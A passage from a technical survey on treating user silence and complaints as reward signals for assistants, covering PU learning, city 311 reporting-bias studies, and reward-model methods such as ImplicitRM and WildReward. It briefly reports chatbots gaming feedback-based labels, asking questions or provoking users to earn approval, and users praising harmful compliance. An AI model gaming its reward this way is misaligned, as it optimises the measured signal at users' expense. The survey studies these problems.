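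About a third of the Google developers' conversations consisted of a single prompt, so no later message could show how the developer reacted. Whether people return to the product gives some indirect evidence of their reaction. Developers with more negative sentiment in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, found that messages of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a student would not continue. Neither result shows how many people left unhappy without saying so, because both rely on what users wrote.

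#### Whether complaints helped training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints can be used to find where a model needs to improve. If so, training on new answers to prompts that drew complaints should improve a model more than training on new answers to random prompts. For each experiment, they took 20,000 conversations, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and trained two older and weaker models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate them. In another version, GPT-4o-mini also received the complaint and could respond to it. For comparison, they trained the models with KTO, which makes responses more likely if users approved of them and less likely if users complained.

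The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
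| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the gain came from imitating a better model. Compared with random prompts, choosing prompts that drew complaints helped Vicuna slightly and hurt Mistral on the short questions of MT-Bench. On WildBench, random prompts did at least as well for both models. Training on new answers written using the text of the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but clearly worse scores on WildBench than training on new answers written without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely.

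These experiments show that genuine complaints are a noisy guide to what a model does badly, but none of them counted silence as approval, so they do not test that rule directly. One reason for the noise may be that complaints depend on the question as well as the answer. In LMSYS, prompts that led to complaints scored lower for quality than random ones, partly because they were less specific, although WildChat showed no such difference. Praise was also unreliable, since many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were attempts to get harmful content from the model, and users praised the model for complying.

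### When users label their own dissatisfaction

The studies above infer dissatisfaction from what users wrote. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them, so it is possible to test how much of that dissatisfaction an outsider can see in the text. The English data contain 107 dialogues with 824 user messages. Saito and colleagues labeled a message "dissatisfied" if it came directly after a response the user had marked, which was true of 17.8% of messages.

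They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A detector scores every message and flags those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dissatisfied, and recall is the share of dissatisfied messages that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%. The baseline is 17.8%, the precision of random guessing at any threshold.

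The table gives the AUPRC of three detectors. BERT-small is a small language model trained on the labels, and GPT-5.1 is a much larger model given only instructions. The anomaly detector flags messages that differ from the rest.

| Text given to the detector | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's response only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
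| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The best result, about 33%, is nearly double the baseline, but about two in three flagged messages are still false alarms on average. BERT-small did almost as well with the assistant's response alone as with the user's reaction, so the reaction added little for this model. The differences are uncertain because each test set had only about 250 messages, about 44 of them dissatisfied. Messages from the same dialogue could also appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the task easier.

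Some messages from dissatisfied users would be hard for anyone to recognize as complaints. One user asked for a profile text for a shop, got one, and wrote only "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". Both marked the response in between as dissatisfying, though "5 more" could just as well come from someone enjoying the list. Conversely, in Japanese data that Saito and colleagues collected, a user told the assistant that it had the wrong television program but did not mark the response as dissatisfying, so a team that records every correction as a complaint would log a false one.

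Cues may also vary with language. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped the anomaly detector in English but mostly did not help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. The samples in those three languages ranged from 6 to 26 dialogues, too few to distinguish a cultural difference from chance.

The label is attached to the message that follows a bad response, so the design cannot include users who left without sending one. The 17.8% is therefore not a base rate for ChatGPT, and the AUPRC applies only to users who kept talking. Users who left must be even harder to find in a log, because there is no later message for a detector to analyze.

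Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, collected the original data to study what dissatisfies users, how they try to resolve it and what difference their knowledge makes. They link several kinds of dissatisfaction to users' limited understanding of language models. Saito and colleagues cite the study's finding that dissatisfied users may change the subject or the type of request, which many labeling rules would record as silence. Chat logs rarely include a measure of how well users understand language models, so if that understanding also affects whether they object, the SAR assumption fails.

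### City complaint lines

Residents of New York can report problems such as broken heating or flooded streets to the city's 311 service. A street without reports may be in good condition, or its residents may not report problems. An assistant's developers face the same ambiguity when users do not complain. An inspector can check the street's condition directly, which developers cannot do with a user's satisfaction.

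#### Heating and hot water

*Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1.6 million complaints about heating and hot water from 2010 to 2018. It explicitly treats the problem as PU learning under the SAR assumption, which lets the reporting rate vary. One part of the model uses features of a building, such as its age, its depth and whether it has a basement, to predict whether it had a heating problem. The other uses features of the neighborhood, such as residents' age, language and voter turnout, to predict whether a household would call about a problem. Expectation-maximization fits both parts together.

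The method distinguishes unreported problems from working heating by using a building's structure to predict problems and its neighborhood to predict whether people report them. A building with no complaints probably had an unreported problem if its structure resembles that of buildings with many complaints and its neighborhood resembles those where few people call. This works only if the neighborhood does not affect the heating. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge a likely exception in areas with higher rents. According to the model, households there called less often, but their landlords may have fixed problems faster.

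The number of households matters a great deal, because one call is enough to report a building. If each household calls with probability q, a building with u households goes unreported only if none of them calls, so

probability of a report = 1 − (1 − q)ᵘ.

In the fitted model, q, the chance that a household reports a problem, is about 7.7% in an average neighborhood. At that rate, at least one household would report a problem 15% of the time in a building with two households, 55% with ten, and 98% with fifty. The formula assumes that households decide independently and that a problem affects all of them. Boxer and colleagues could not check either assumption with their data.

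Neighborhood differences were smaller. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of Black residents raised the odds that a household would call by about 42%. The same increase in the share of households with children lowered the odds by about 13%. The higher odds in neighborhoods with more Black residents may partly reflect more frequent or more serious problems, since the model records only whether a building had any problem during a heating season.

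A second analysis avoids some of these difficulties by leaving out buildings with no calls. It compares each remaining building with others of similar size whose problems lasted about as long, to find those with unusually few calls per household per day. In both analyses, reporting was lower in areas with more elderly people, more households with children and more speakers of Asian languages who had limited English. The effects in the second analysis were small. For instance, an increase of one standard deviation in elderly residents lowered a building's rank among its peers by less than one percentile.

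In one part of Staten Island, residents of three large buildings for the elderly, with 265 apartments in total, made only 12 calls in eight heating seasons. The model estimated a much higher rate of unreported problems there than in the surrounding area, because the buildings had structures associated with failures and the residents belonged to groups that seldom call. This estimate is plausible, but Boxer and colleagues had no independent record of the heating in buildings where nobody complained.

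#### Flooding after a storm

Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, interpret missing flood reports using the fact that floods spread across neighboring areas. An area with no reports probably flooded if several areas around it reported flooding, and probably stayed dry if none did. Their model estimates how strongly flooding in one area predicts flooding in neighboring areas, and the probability that residents report a flood.

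One study used data from 2,221 small areas of New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021 to fit two versions of a model, one with a constant reporting rate and one in which the rate depends on an area's population, income, education, race, age and home ownership. Across three storms, the second version's estimated reporting rates ranged from about 10% to 90% across areas. On average, the rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents.

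The two versions predicted later reports almost equally well. Trained on reports from roughly the first four hours after Ida, they reached AUCs of 68.2% with a constant reporting rate and 68.0% with a varying one. Agostini and colleagues also ran simulations in which reporting rates varied and they knew which silent areas had flooded. The varying-rate version identified those areas with an AUC of 64.2%, compared with 52.0% for the constant-rate version. A model can therefore predict reports well and still do little better than chance at finding unreported flooding.

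When Agostini and colleagues used the models to choose 100 areas with no reports for inspection, the model that assumed a constant reporting rate served a smaller share of non-white residents and of residents without a high school degree. But they had no record of where flooding had occurred, so they could not confirm with real data that the other model chose better.

#### Reports compared with inspections

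*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) combines 9.6 million reports to 311 from 2021 to 2023, covering 139 types of problem, with about a million inspection ratings for five of those types, including street conditions, parks and rodents. A poor rating in a place where nobody filed a report is direct evidence of an unreported problem.

This works only if complaints do not decide where inspectors go, since otherwise silent places would have few ratings. Balachandar and colleagues therefore kept only inspections that were not prompted by a report. The city's rodent data do not record why an inspector visited, so the researchers kept visits from weeks when inspectors also checked many other buildings in the same area, which suggests a scheduled round.

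Reports were a poor indicator of conditions. Their correlation with ratings in the test periods was 0.018, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model trained only on reports predicted ratings with a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.53 for one trained on both. When Balachandar and colleagues removed most of the ratings, reports helped compensate for the missing ratings for rodents but added little for the other four types.

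With ratings available, the model can compare places in similar condition. Among these, areas with higher incomes, more university graduates, denser populations and more white residents reported more. Places in worse condition also drew more reports. The effect of income was nearly as large as that of condition (coefficients of 0.173 and −0.197, where a lower rating means a worse condition), although the comparison is exact only if both variables use the same scale. For the 134 types without ratings, the model uses the average reporting behavior of the five types with ratings, which is a considerable assumption.

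The three studies of New York do not agree on who stays silent.

| Study | How it identifies unreported problems | Areas with higher incomes or rents | Areas with more white or Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer and colleagues | Features of the building | Report less | More Black residents, more reports |
| Agostini and colleagues | Reports from neighboring areas | Report more | More white residents, more reports |
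| Balachandar and colleagues | Inspections | Report more | More white residents, more reports |

The findings may conflict because people behave differently when their heating fails than when their street floods. The methods could also explain the conflict, since Boxer and colleagues cannot fully separate how readily people call from how bad their problem is. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without inspections of the heating itself.

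### Whether one label frequency is plausible for an assistant

None of these studies measures the share of dissatisfied assistant users who complain, but together they make it very doubtful that this share is constant, as the SCAR assumption requires. The comparison with inspections is the best evidence, because it finds differences in reporting between places in similar condition. The range from 10% to 90% for flood reports is weaker evidence, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how floods spread. The evidence for assistants is indirect. Whether an outsider can see dissatisfaction depends on how a user writes, and complaints in LMSYS followed vaguer prompts more often. Differences in dissatisfaction itself could also explain either effect.

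A developer should not apply the numbers from these city studies to an assistant. A failed boiler may leave fifty households cold, and only one of them has to call for it to be reported, whereas usually only one user sees an assistant's bad answer. Residents also know when their heating is off, while a user may not notice a false statement. Both differences suggest that a larger share of failures goes unreported in a chat log than in a large apartment building. The city studies' findings also differ on which groups complain less, so a developer can't safely assume that the same groups complain less to an assistant.

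The methods carry over better. Agostini and colleagues' results are a reason not to choose a correction based on how well it predicts future complaints. Their use of neighboring areas has a rough counterpart when many users receive the same answer or encounter the same fault, because complaints from some are evidence about the silent ones. This would not help with an answer that only one person saw.

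Independent checks are the most useful idea to borrow. A team would have to review a random sample of conversations, because a sample drawn from complaints would miss the silent failures. Experts could then judge whether the answers were correct, but not whether users were satisfied. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. Estimating the label frequency for dissatisfaction therefore still requires a random survey of users, including those who left after one answer.

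## Simulations that hide labels from a reward model

Researchers rarely know whether a silent user was satisfied, but they can simulate silence using a dataset in which every response has a quality label. They hide most of the labels according to a rule, train a reward model on what remains and test it against the full labels. They then know the correct label for every silent case, and they can set the label frequency. However, the researchers choose the hiding rule, so the results apply to real silence only as far as the rule resembles what users do.

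Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit RM*, apply this design to the opposite case, where users signal only approval. Their simulated users copy only responses they like, but not all of them. A naive model treats every uncopied response as bad, just as Han and colleagues labeled every response without a heart as 0. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, instead estimates which of the uncopied responses users liked.

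### How ImplicitRM treats silence

For each response, ImplicitRM estimates the probability p that the user likes it and the probability a that the user is active, meaning willing to act on an opinion. Users fall into four hidden groups, depending on whether they like the response and whether they are active. The table shows these groups for 100 users with p = 60% and a = 30%, and what each group would correspond to in a complaint log.

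| Group | Users | Recorded | Counterpart in a complaint log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the response, active | 18 | Copy | Dissatisfied, complains |
| Dislikes it, active | 12 | Silence | Satisfied, would have complained if dissatisfied |
| Likes it, passive | 42 | Silence | Dissatisfied, says nothing |
| Dislikes it, passive | 28 | Silence | Satisfied, would have said nothing anyway |

The log shows 18 copies and 82 silent users. Since 42 of the 82 liked the response, ImplicitRM counts each silent case as 51% of a good example and 49% of a bad one. The general weight for "good" is

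p(1 − a) / (1 − pa),

which is Elkan and Noto's weight for an unlabeled case, with a propensity that can vary in place of the constant c. (Wang, Yang and colleagues print different expressions for two of the groups. Those expressions don't add up to 1 with the third, so they are presumably misprints.)

Both estimators are small neural networks that read the same numerical representation of the prompt and response, which a language model supplies. Each round of training has four steps:

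1. Calculate p and a for a batch of responses.
2. Use them to calculate the probability of each hidden group, and hold these probabilities fixed for the rest of the round.
3. Update the estimate of p. Copied responses count as good, and silent ones count as partly good and partly bad.
4. Update the estimate of a in the same way. Here a silent case counts as partly active, with a weight of 12/82 in the example.

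A developer with a complaint log can follow the same steps with the classes swapped. The probability of dissatisfaction d(x) replaces the estimate p, the complaint propensity e(x) replaces a, and the reward is 1 − d(x).

### What the simulations found

Wang, Yang and colleagues used three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's overall scores for responses to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues graded for the severity of possible harm. They split each dataset at its median score into responses that users "like" and "dislike", and hid labels only in the training data.

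The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's scores explain. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that gives every response the average score gets 0.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative PU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best of the 15 alternatives to ImplicitRM | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
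| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Treating silence as a definite label did a great deal of damage, but most of the improvement from correcting this did not require ImplicitRM. Non-negative PU (Kiryo and colleagues, 2017) achieved more than four fifths of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive model on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and two fifths on PKU-SafeRLHF.

On each dataset, at least one alternative had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM, although Wang, Yang and colleagues write that ImplicitRM was best on every measure. One of ImplicitRM's figures for HelpSteer must also be wrong. Its reported root mean squared error is 0.292 and its reported R² is 0.311, but judging by how the two measures relate for the other methods on that test set, an error of 0.292 would mean an R² of about 0.61. The reported R² is the more cautious figure.

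A larger language model did not make up for bad labels. The naive method reached 0.613 on PKU-SafeRLHF with representations from a 32-billion-parameter model, while ImplicitRM reached 0.689 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

The gap between the methods shrank sharply as the log recorded more approval. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive model was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, and about 0.1 when they copied 90%. PU theory predicts this, because at 90% few liked responses are left uncopied.

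#### Effects on the trained policy

Wang, Yang and colleagues then used reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. A language model judged whether each response was safe. The middle column of scores gives the best result among three other corrections they tried.

| Policy | Test | Naive reward | Best other correction | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
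| Qwen2.5, 7B | HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B | HarmBench | 90.8% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3, 4B | StrongReject | 92.2% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | WildGuardMix | 80.9% | 87.0% | 89.7% |

These scores are better evidence than R² that the naive reward ranks responses badly. The training method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and normally standardizes their rewards within that group. Multiplying every reward by a constant would then change almost nothing, so if the naive model's only fault were its scale, it should have trained an equally safe policy. The comparison is small, however, with only 20 training steps and four responses per prompt. Each combination also has only one score, so the variation between runs is unknown.

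The judge counted every refusal of a harmful request as safe, so a policy that refuses everything would score 100%. There is also no score for either policy before training, so it is unclear how much of each policy's safety was already there.

Users also seem unlikely to copy only harmless responses. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them is probably pleased, like the LMSYS users who praised a model for complying. Training on real approval data might therefore produce a less safe policy, however well the developer corrected for silence.

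### How the simulation hid the labels

Wang, Yang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for propensities that vary. They argue that most PU methods fail on user feedback because people copy some kinds of answer far more readily than others. A fair test would need simulated users who behave this way. The appendix of *Implicit RM* describes a different rule:

- A user who likes a response is active with probability 1.
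- A user who dislikes a response is active with probability 0.5.
- A random selection of the liked responses then loses its labels, until the share still recorded as copied reaches a chosen level, α.

The probability of 0.5 has no effect on the data, because a disliked response goes uncopied whether or not the user is active. Before the random selection, every liked response counts as copied, and the naive labels are correct. All the hidden labels therefore come from the random selection, which gives every liked response the same chance of being copied, whether it is a factual answer or small talk. This is the selected completely at random (SCAR) assumption, with α as the label frequency.

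The simulation therefore cannot show whether ImplicitRM handles uneven propensities. ImplicitRM's lead over non-negative PU must come from something else, because the simulation satisfied SCAR, the assumption that non-negative PU makes.

One possible source is the base rate. Non-negative PU and the older unbiased method both require the share of responses that users like as an input, and Wang, Yang and colleagues do not say what value they supplied. Splitting at the median produces unequal groups when many responses share the median score, and the reported errors imply that users liked either about 30% or about 70% of the test responses in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. An input of 50% would therefore have seriously handicapped the PU methods. If they were given the true value instead, ImplicitRM outperformed them without that information, which a developer would also lack.

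The naive model's low R² is also ambiguous. Under SCAR, the naive model should rank responses correctly but score them on the wrong scale, which lowers R². Wang, Yang and colleagues report no measure of ranking, such as AUC, and did not test the simplest remedy, dividing the naive output by the label frequency.

### Why the data do not determine the two estimates

The main theoretical support for ImplicitRM is a theorem that its loss is unbiased, meaning that if the probabilities of the hidden groups are correct, the loss that trains p equals, on average, the loss calculated from full labels. For instance, in the example with 100 users, the 18 copies count as fully good and the 82 silent cases count as 42/82 good each. The total is 60, which matches the number of users who liked the response.

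This condition is hard to meet because ImplicitRM calculates the group probabilities from p and a, the two values it is trying to learn, and the log determines only their product. Suppose training swaps the two values, giving p = 30% and a = 60%. The product is still 18%. The method then estimates that 12 of the 82 silent users liked the response. Adding the 18 who weren't silent gives 30 out of 100, so the next update leaves p at 30%. Every other pair with a product of 18% is equally stable. The theorem describes what happens at the correct pair but doesn't show that training will reach it.

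Bekker and colleagues narrowed the choice by letting the propensity depend on only a few chosen features. ImplicitRM has no such restriction. Its two networks have the same shape, take the same input and follow symmetric update rules. If they began with equal outputs, they would receive equal updates and stay equal, and each would end at the square root of the copying rate. At a copying rate of 18%, both would output about 42%, although the true value of p is 60%. Real networks start from different random weights, so their outputs will not match exactly, but nothing in the procedure makes one network learn preference and the other learn activity.

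A square root would still raise R² considerably in this simulation. Suppose users like half of all responses, and a naive model separates the two classes perfectly, scoring liked responses α and disliked ones 0.

| Liked responses that users copy, α | R² of the naive score | R² of its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The ranking is perfect in every cell. The square root only moves the scores closer to 1, and its advantage shrinks as α rises, much as ImplicitRM's lead did on UltraFeedback. So a higher R² is not evidence that the method has separated preference from activity. The comparison doesn't prove that ImplicitRM learned a square root, and the safety scores suggest that it also improved the ranking.

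The difference could be serious with real complaints, because taking square roots keeps the naive order. In the earlier example, a policy would still learn to prefer the confidently wrong response B to the incomplete response A.

#### What happened when parts of the method were missing

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of ImplicitRM. One assumes that no silent user liked the response, and the other keeps the estimate of *a* fixed. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which version produced which results, so the figures show only that both did worse than the full method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.787 to 0.685 for one version and 0.646 for the other. On UltraFeedback it fell from 0.521 to 0.446 and 0.395, and on HelpSteer from 0.311 to 0.244 and 0.219.

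The loss from fixing *a* probably arose because they chose a wrong value. They take it as a sign that propensities differ between responses, but in these data the propensity is the same for all liked responses, so the right fixed value would have been ideal.

The other version assumes that no silent user liked the response, so every silent case counts as entirely bad and the loss for p is the naive model's loss. It should therefore have matched the naive model, but its R² was higher by at least 0.09 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.10 on HelpSteer and about 0.25 on UltraFeedback, whichever set of figures belongs to it. Something other than the treatment of silence, perhaps tuning or the joint training of two networks, apparently accounts for part of ImplicitRM's advantage. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, this unexplained difference is larger than ImplicitRM's lead over non-negative PU.

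### When the recorded feedback is also wrong

ImplicitRM assumes that users like everything they copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues list accidental clicks as a problem for future work. The equivalent in a complaint log is a false complaint.

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, address both wrong and selective feedback. For wrong feedback, they model how errors arise and adjust the loss so that it is provably equivalent to the loss on data without errors. For selective feedback, they assume that people mostly react to responses they feel strongly about, and weight each example using the probability that a user would give feedback on that response.

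Both corrections require quantities that a complaint log does not provide. The first depends on how common false complaints are, which a team could estimate by checking a sample of complaints by hand. The weighting is harder to apply to a complaint log. When users record both approval and disapproval, a weighted sample of their reactions can represent all users, but when they record only complaints, the weighting needs the negative term in Bekker and colleagues' version.

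Wang, Pan and colleagues report that CausalRM improved policies' scores by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. The largest gains for ImplicitRM on these tests were 15.3% and 10.5% over the naive reward. These percentages don't show that CausalRM is the better method, because a relative gain depends on the baseline's score, and the two sets of experiments may have used different baselines and rules for hiding labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an unrelated method, also called CausalRM, meant to make reward models less sensitive to superficial features such as length and flattery.

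### Checking the hidden labels against experts

In medical reports, people rather than a random number generator decide what to leave out. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* studies models that learn to describe X-rays from doctors' reports. If a report doesn't mention an enlarged heart, the heart may be normal, or the doctor may have had more urgent things to write about. A model that treats every omission as a healthy finding learns to leave out findings too.

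Radiologists' readings of the images show how often this happens.

| Finding | Present but missing from the report | Reports without a mention where it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

The label frequency is 100% minus the first percentage, so it ranges from 89% down to 56%. Doctors almost always mentioned an effusion when there was one, but their silence was the least reliable sign that a patient didn't have one, because effusions were far more common than the other findings. A team comparing kinds of conversation could make the reverse mistake and distrust silence after some kind of request because most dissatisfied users say nothing. If that kind of request rarely goes wrong, silence may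 still be good evidence of satisfaction.

The proposed remedy, PU-DPO, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each finding, PU-DPO edits the model's report into two versions, one that mentions the finding and one that omits it. Ordinary DPO would prefer the version that agrees with the doctor's report. PU-DPO treats that preference as reliable only when the doctor's report mentions the finding. For findings the doctor doesn't mention, it uses the unbiased PU risk, with a known or estimated base rate for each finding.

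PU-DPO allows the label frequency to differ between narrow types of finding, such as a small effusion on the left side, and assumes SCAR within each type. This is more plausible than assuming one frequency for everything, but still doubtful. Doctors may omit an enlarged heart from the report when they ordered the image to check the position of a tube or other device. The device is usually visible in the image, so the chance of an omission would depend on the image even within one type of finding. PU-DPO detected more findings than standard methods did, and recovered more of those that reports had omitted, both in partly simulated tests and on images with expert labels. An assistant's developers could similarly assume a constant label frequency within each type of failure, but they would need their own experts, in place of the radiologists, to check that assumption.

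PU learning can also check language models that judge responses. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider a model that compares pairs of responses, with people verifying only some of its verdicts. The confirmed verdicts are the labeled class, and the unchecked ones are unlabeled. Their method, PUAudit, represents each verdict as the difference between a reward model's internal representations of the winning and losing responses. It then matches a chosen share, m, of the unchecked verdicts to the confirmed ones they most resemble, and reverses verdicts that match poorly.

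Zhang, Ding and colleagues prove that the matched verdicts are correct if m is no larger than the base rate of correct verdicts, given enough confirmed examples and a clear separation between correct and incorrect verdicts. But m must not be far below that rate either. If 80% of the verdicts are right and m is 60%, up to a quarter of the right verdicts may go unmatched, and PUAudit would reverse them. The proof also assumes that the confirmed verdicts are a random sample of all the correct ones, but Zhang, Ding and colleagues note that human reviewers concentrate on fluent or important responses. A correct verdict about an awkward but accurate response could therefore look unlike anything in the confirmed set, and PUAudit could reverse it.

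## Training experiments that read silence in different ways

A team that trains on real conversations must decide how to treat those in which nobody complains. Researchers have tried counting them as good, looking for evidence that some of them were good, leaving them out, and waiting for users to give a clear verdict. The experiments' data and models differ too much to compare scores directly, but most of the experiments include their own comparison that is relevant to this decision.

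### Counting neutral reactions as good

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) labeled 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, as good or bad according to the user's next message. They trained a classifier to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it. To test a labeling rule, they sampled 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot, picked the one the classifier scored highest, and asked crowdworkers to compare it with BlenderBot's ordinary reply.

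Two of the rules differ only in how they treat a neutral message. One labels a reply good if the next message is positive or neutral in tone, and the other only if it is positive. Both also require the next message to have at least five words. They label every other reply bad, so the stricter rule counts a neutral reaction as disapproval instead of leaving it out.

The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage that it lost.

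| A reply is good if the next message | Win rate | p-value | Replies that seek information | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (BlenderBot's ordinary replies) | – | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| is positive or neutral, with 5 or more words | +8.5 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| is positive, with 5 or more words | +6.5 | above 0.10 | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
| expresses joy, with 5 or more words | +9.5 | below 0.05 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |
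| has 20 or more words | +12.0 | below 0.05 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| exists | −1.0 | above 0.10 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |

The win rates of +8.5 and +6.5 do not show that counting neutral messages as good is better. Each comes from 200 comparisons and has a standard error of almost 6 points. The reported p-values match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give the first result a p-value of about 0.14. Pang and colleagues collected the second hundred comparisons only for rules that looked promising after the first hundred, which makes the reported gains slightly too high on average.

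The difference in behavior is clearer. A language model classified 120 of 200 replies as information-seeking under the rule that accepts neutral messages, compared with 82 under the stricter rule, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is probably because people usually answer a question in a neutral tone and in more than five words, so a chatbot can get a good label just by asking one. Off-topic requests for information made up 8% of replies under the first rule and 3.5% under the second. The gap in controversial replies, 26 against 19, is small enough to be chance.

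The last rule in the table counts any further message as approval and leaving as disapproval. Training with it raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% without making replies more popular with crowdworkers. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering once more. This rule counts an angry answer as approval, just as a rule based only on complaints counts an angry exit as approval.

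These results are weak evidence about a complaint log in which leaving also counts as good. The tone of a message is also a rough guide to what the user thought of the reply. Someone who tells a chatbot about a terrible day writes a negative message without criticizing the chatbot, and "I asked about dogs" is a complaint in a neutral tone. Choosing among 20 candidates optimizes less strongly for the classifier's score than reinforcement learning would, so a policy trained with reinforcement learning on the same labels might ask even more questions.

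### Promoting some neutral reactions

Peng and colleagues trained the reward model WildReward on WildChat, using a neutral reaction only if something nearby suggested approval. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. If Peng and colleagues had counted every neutral message as approval, about 99% of the good examples in this sample would have come from silence.

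Their procedure treats neutral messages as follows:

1. A language model sorts each follow-up message into one of five levels, from rejection to clear satisfaction. The middle level is neutral, and the model has instructions to choose it unless there is strong evidence for another.
2. A neutral message moves up to the positive group if the same user gave positive feedback within two turns and the two messages are similar in meaning (a cosine similarity above 0.6).
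3. All remaining neutral messages are dropped.

The second step added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. Peng and colleagues checked 20 cases, and 18 supported the idea behind the step. With a sample that small, the true share of supporting cases could be from about 68% to 99%.

The first step assigns labels even when the user's message is unclear. In those cases, the prompt lets the language model judge the assistant's response itself and mark a good response as approved and a poor one as rejected. Some labels may therefore reflect the language model's opinion, and Peng and colleagues do not report how many. The ratio of negative to positive messages was 17 to 1 in the sample of 10,000, but only about 3 to 1 in the final dataset, even before the second step. Part of the change comes from a new category for users who build on an answer with enthusiasm, and the language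 model's own judgments may account for some of the rest.

WildReward learns from the four remaining levels, numbered 1 to 4. For each response, it estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction lies above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20% give a reward of 2.7.

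The larger WildReward model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores correct answers higher than merely polished ones. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, the larger WildReward model scored 86.0%, and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They repeatedly sampled eight responses to a prompt and trained Llama to make the response with the highest reward more likely relative to the one with the lowest. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a reward model trained on conventional preference pairs.

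Apart from their effect on refusals, the promoted messages contributed little. Without them, the smaller version lost about two points each in chat and mathematics, and 0.3 points in coding. Peng and colleagues did not train a version that counted the remaining neutral messages as good, so it is unclear how much dropping those messages helped.

#### Why dropping silence does not remove the bias

A model trained only on clear reactions estimates how likely a user is to be pleased, given that the user reacted. If satisfied users praise a response with probability a, and dissatisfied users complain with probability e, this is

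a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + ed).

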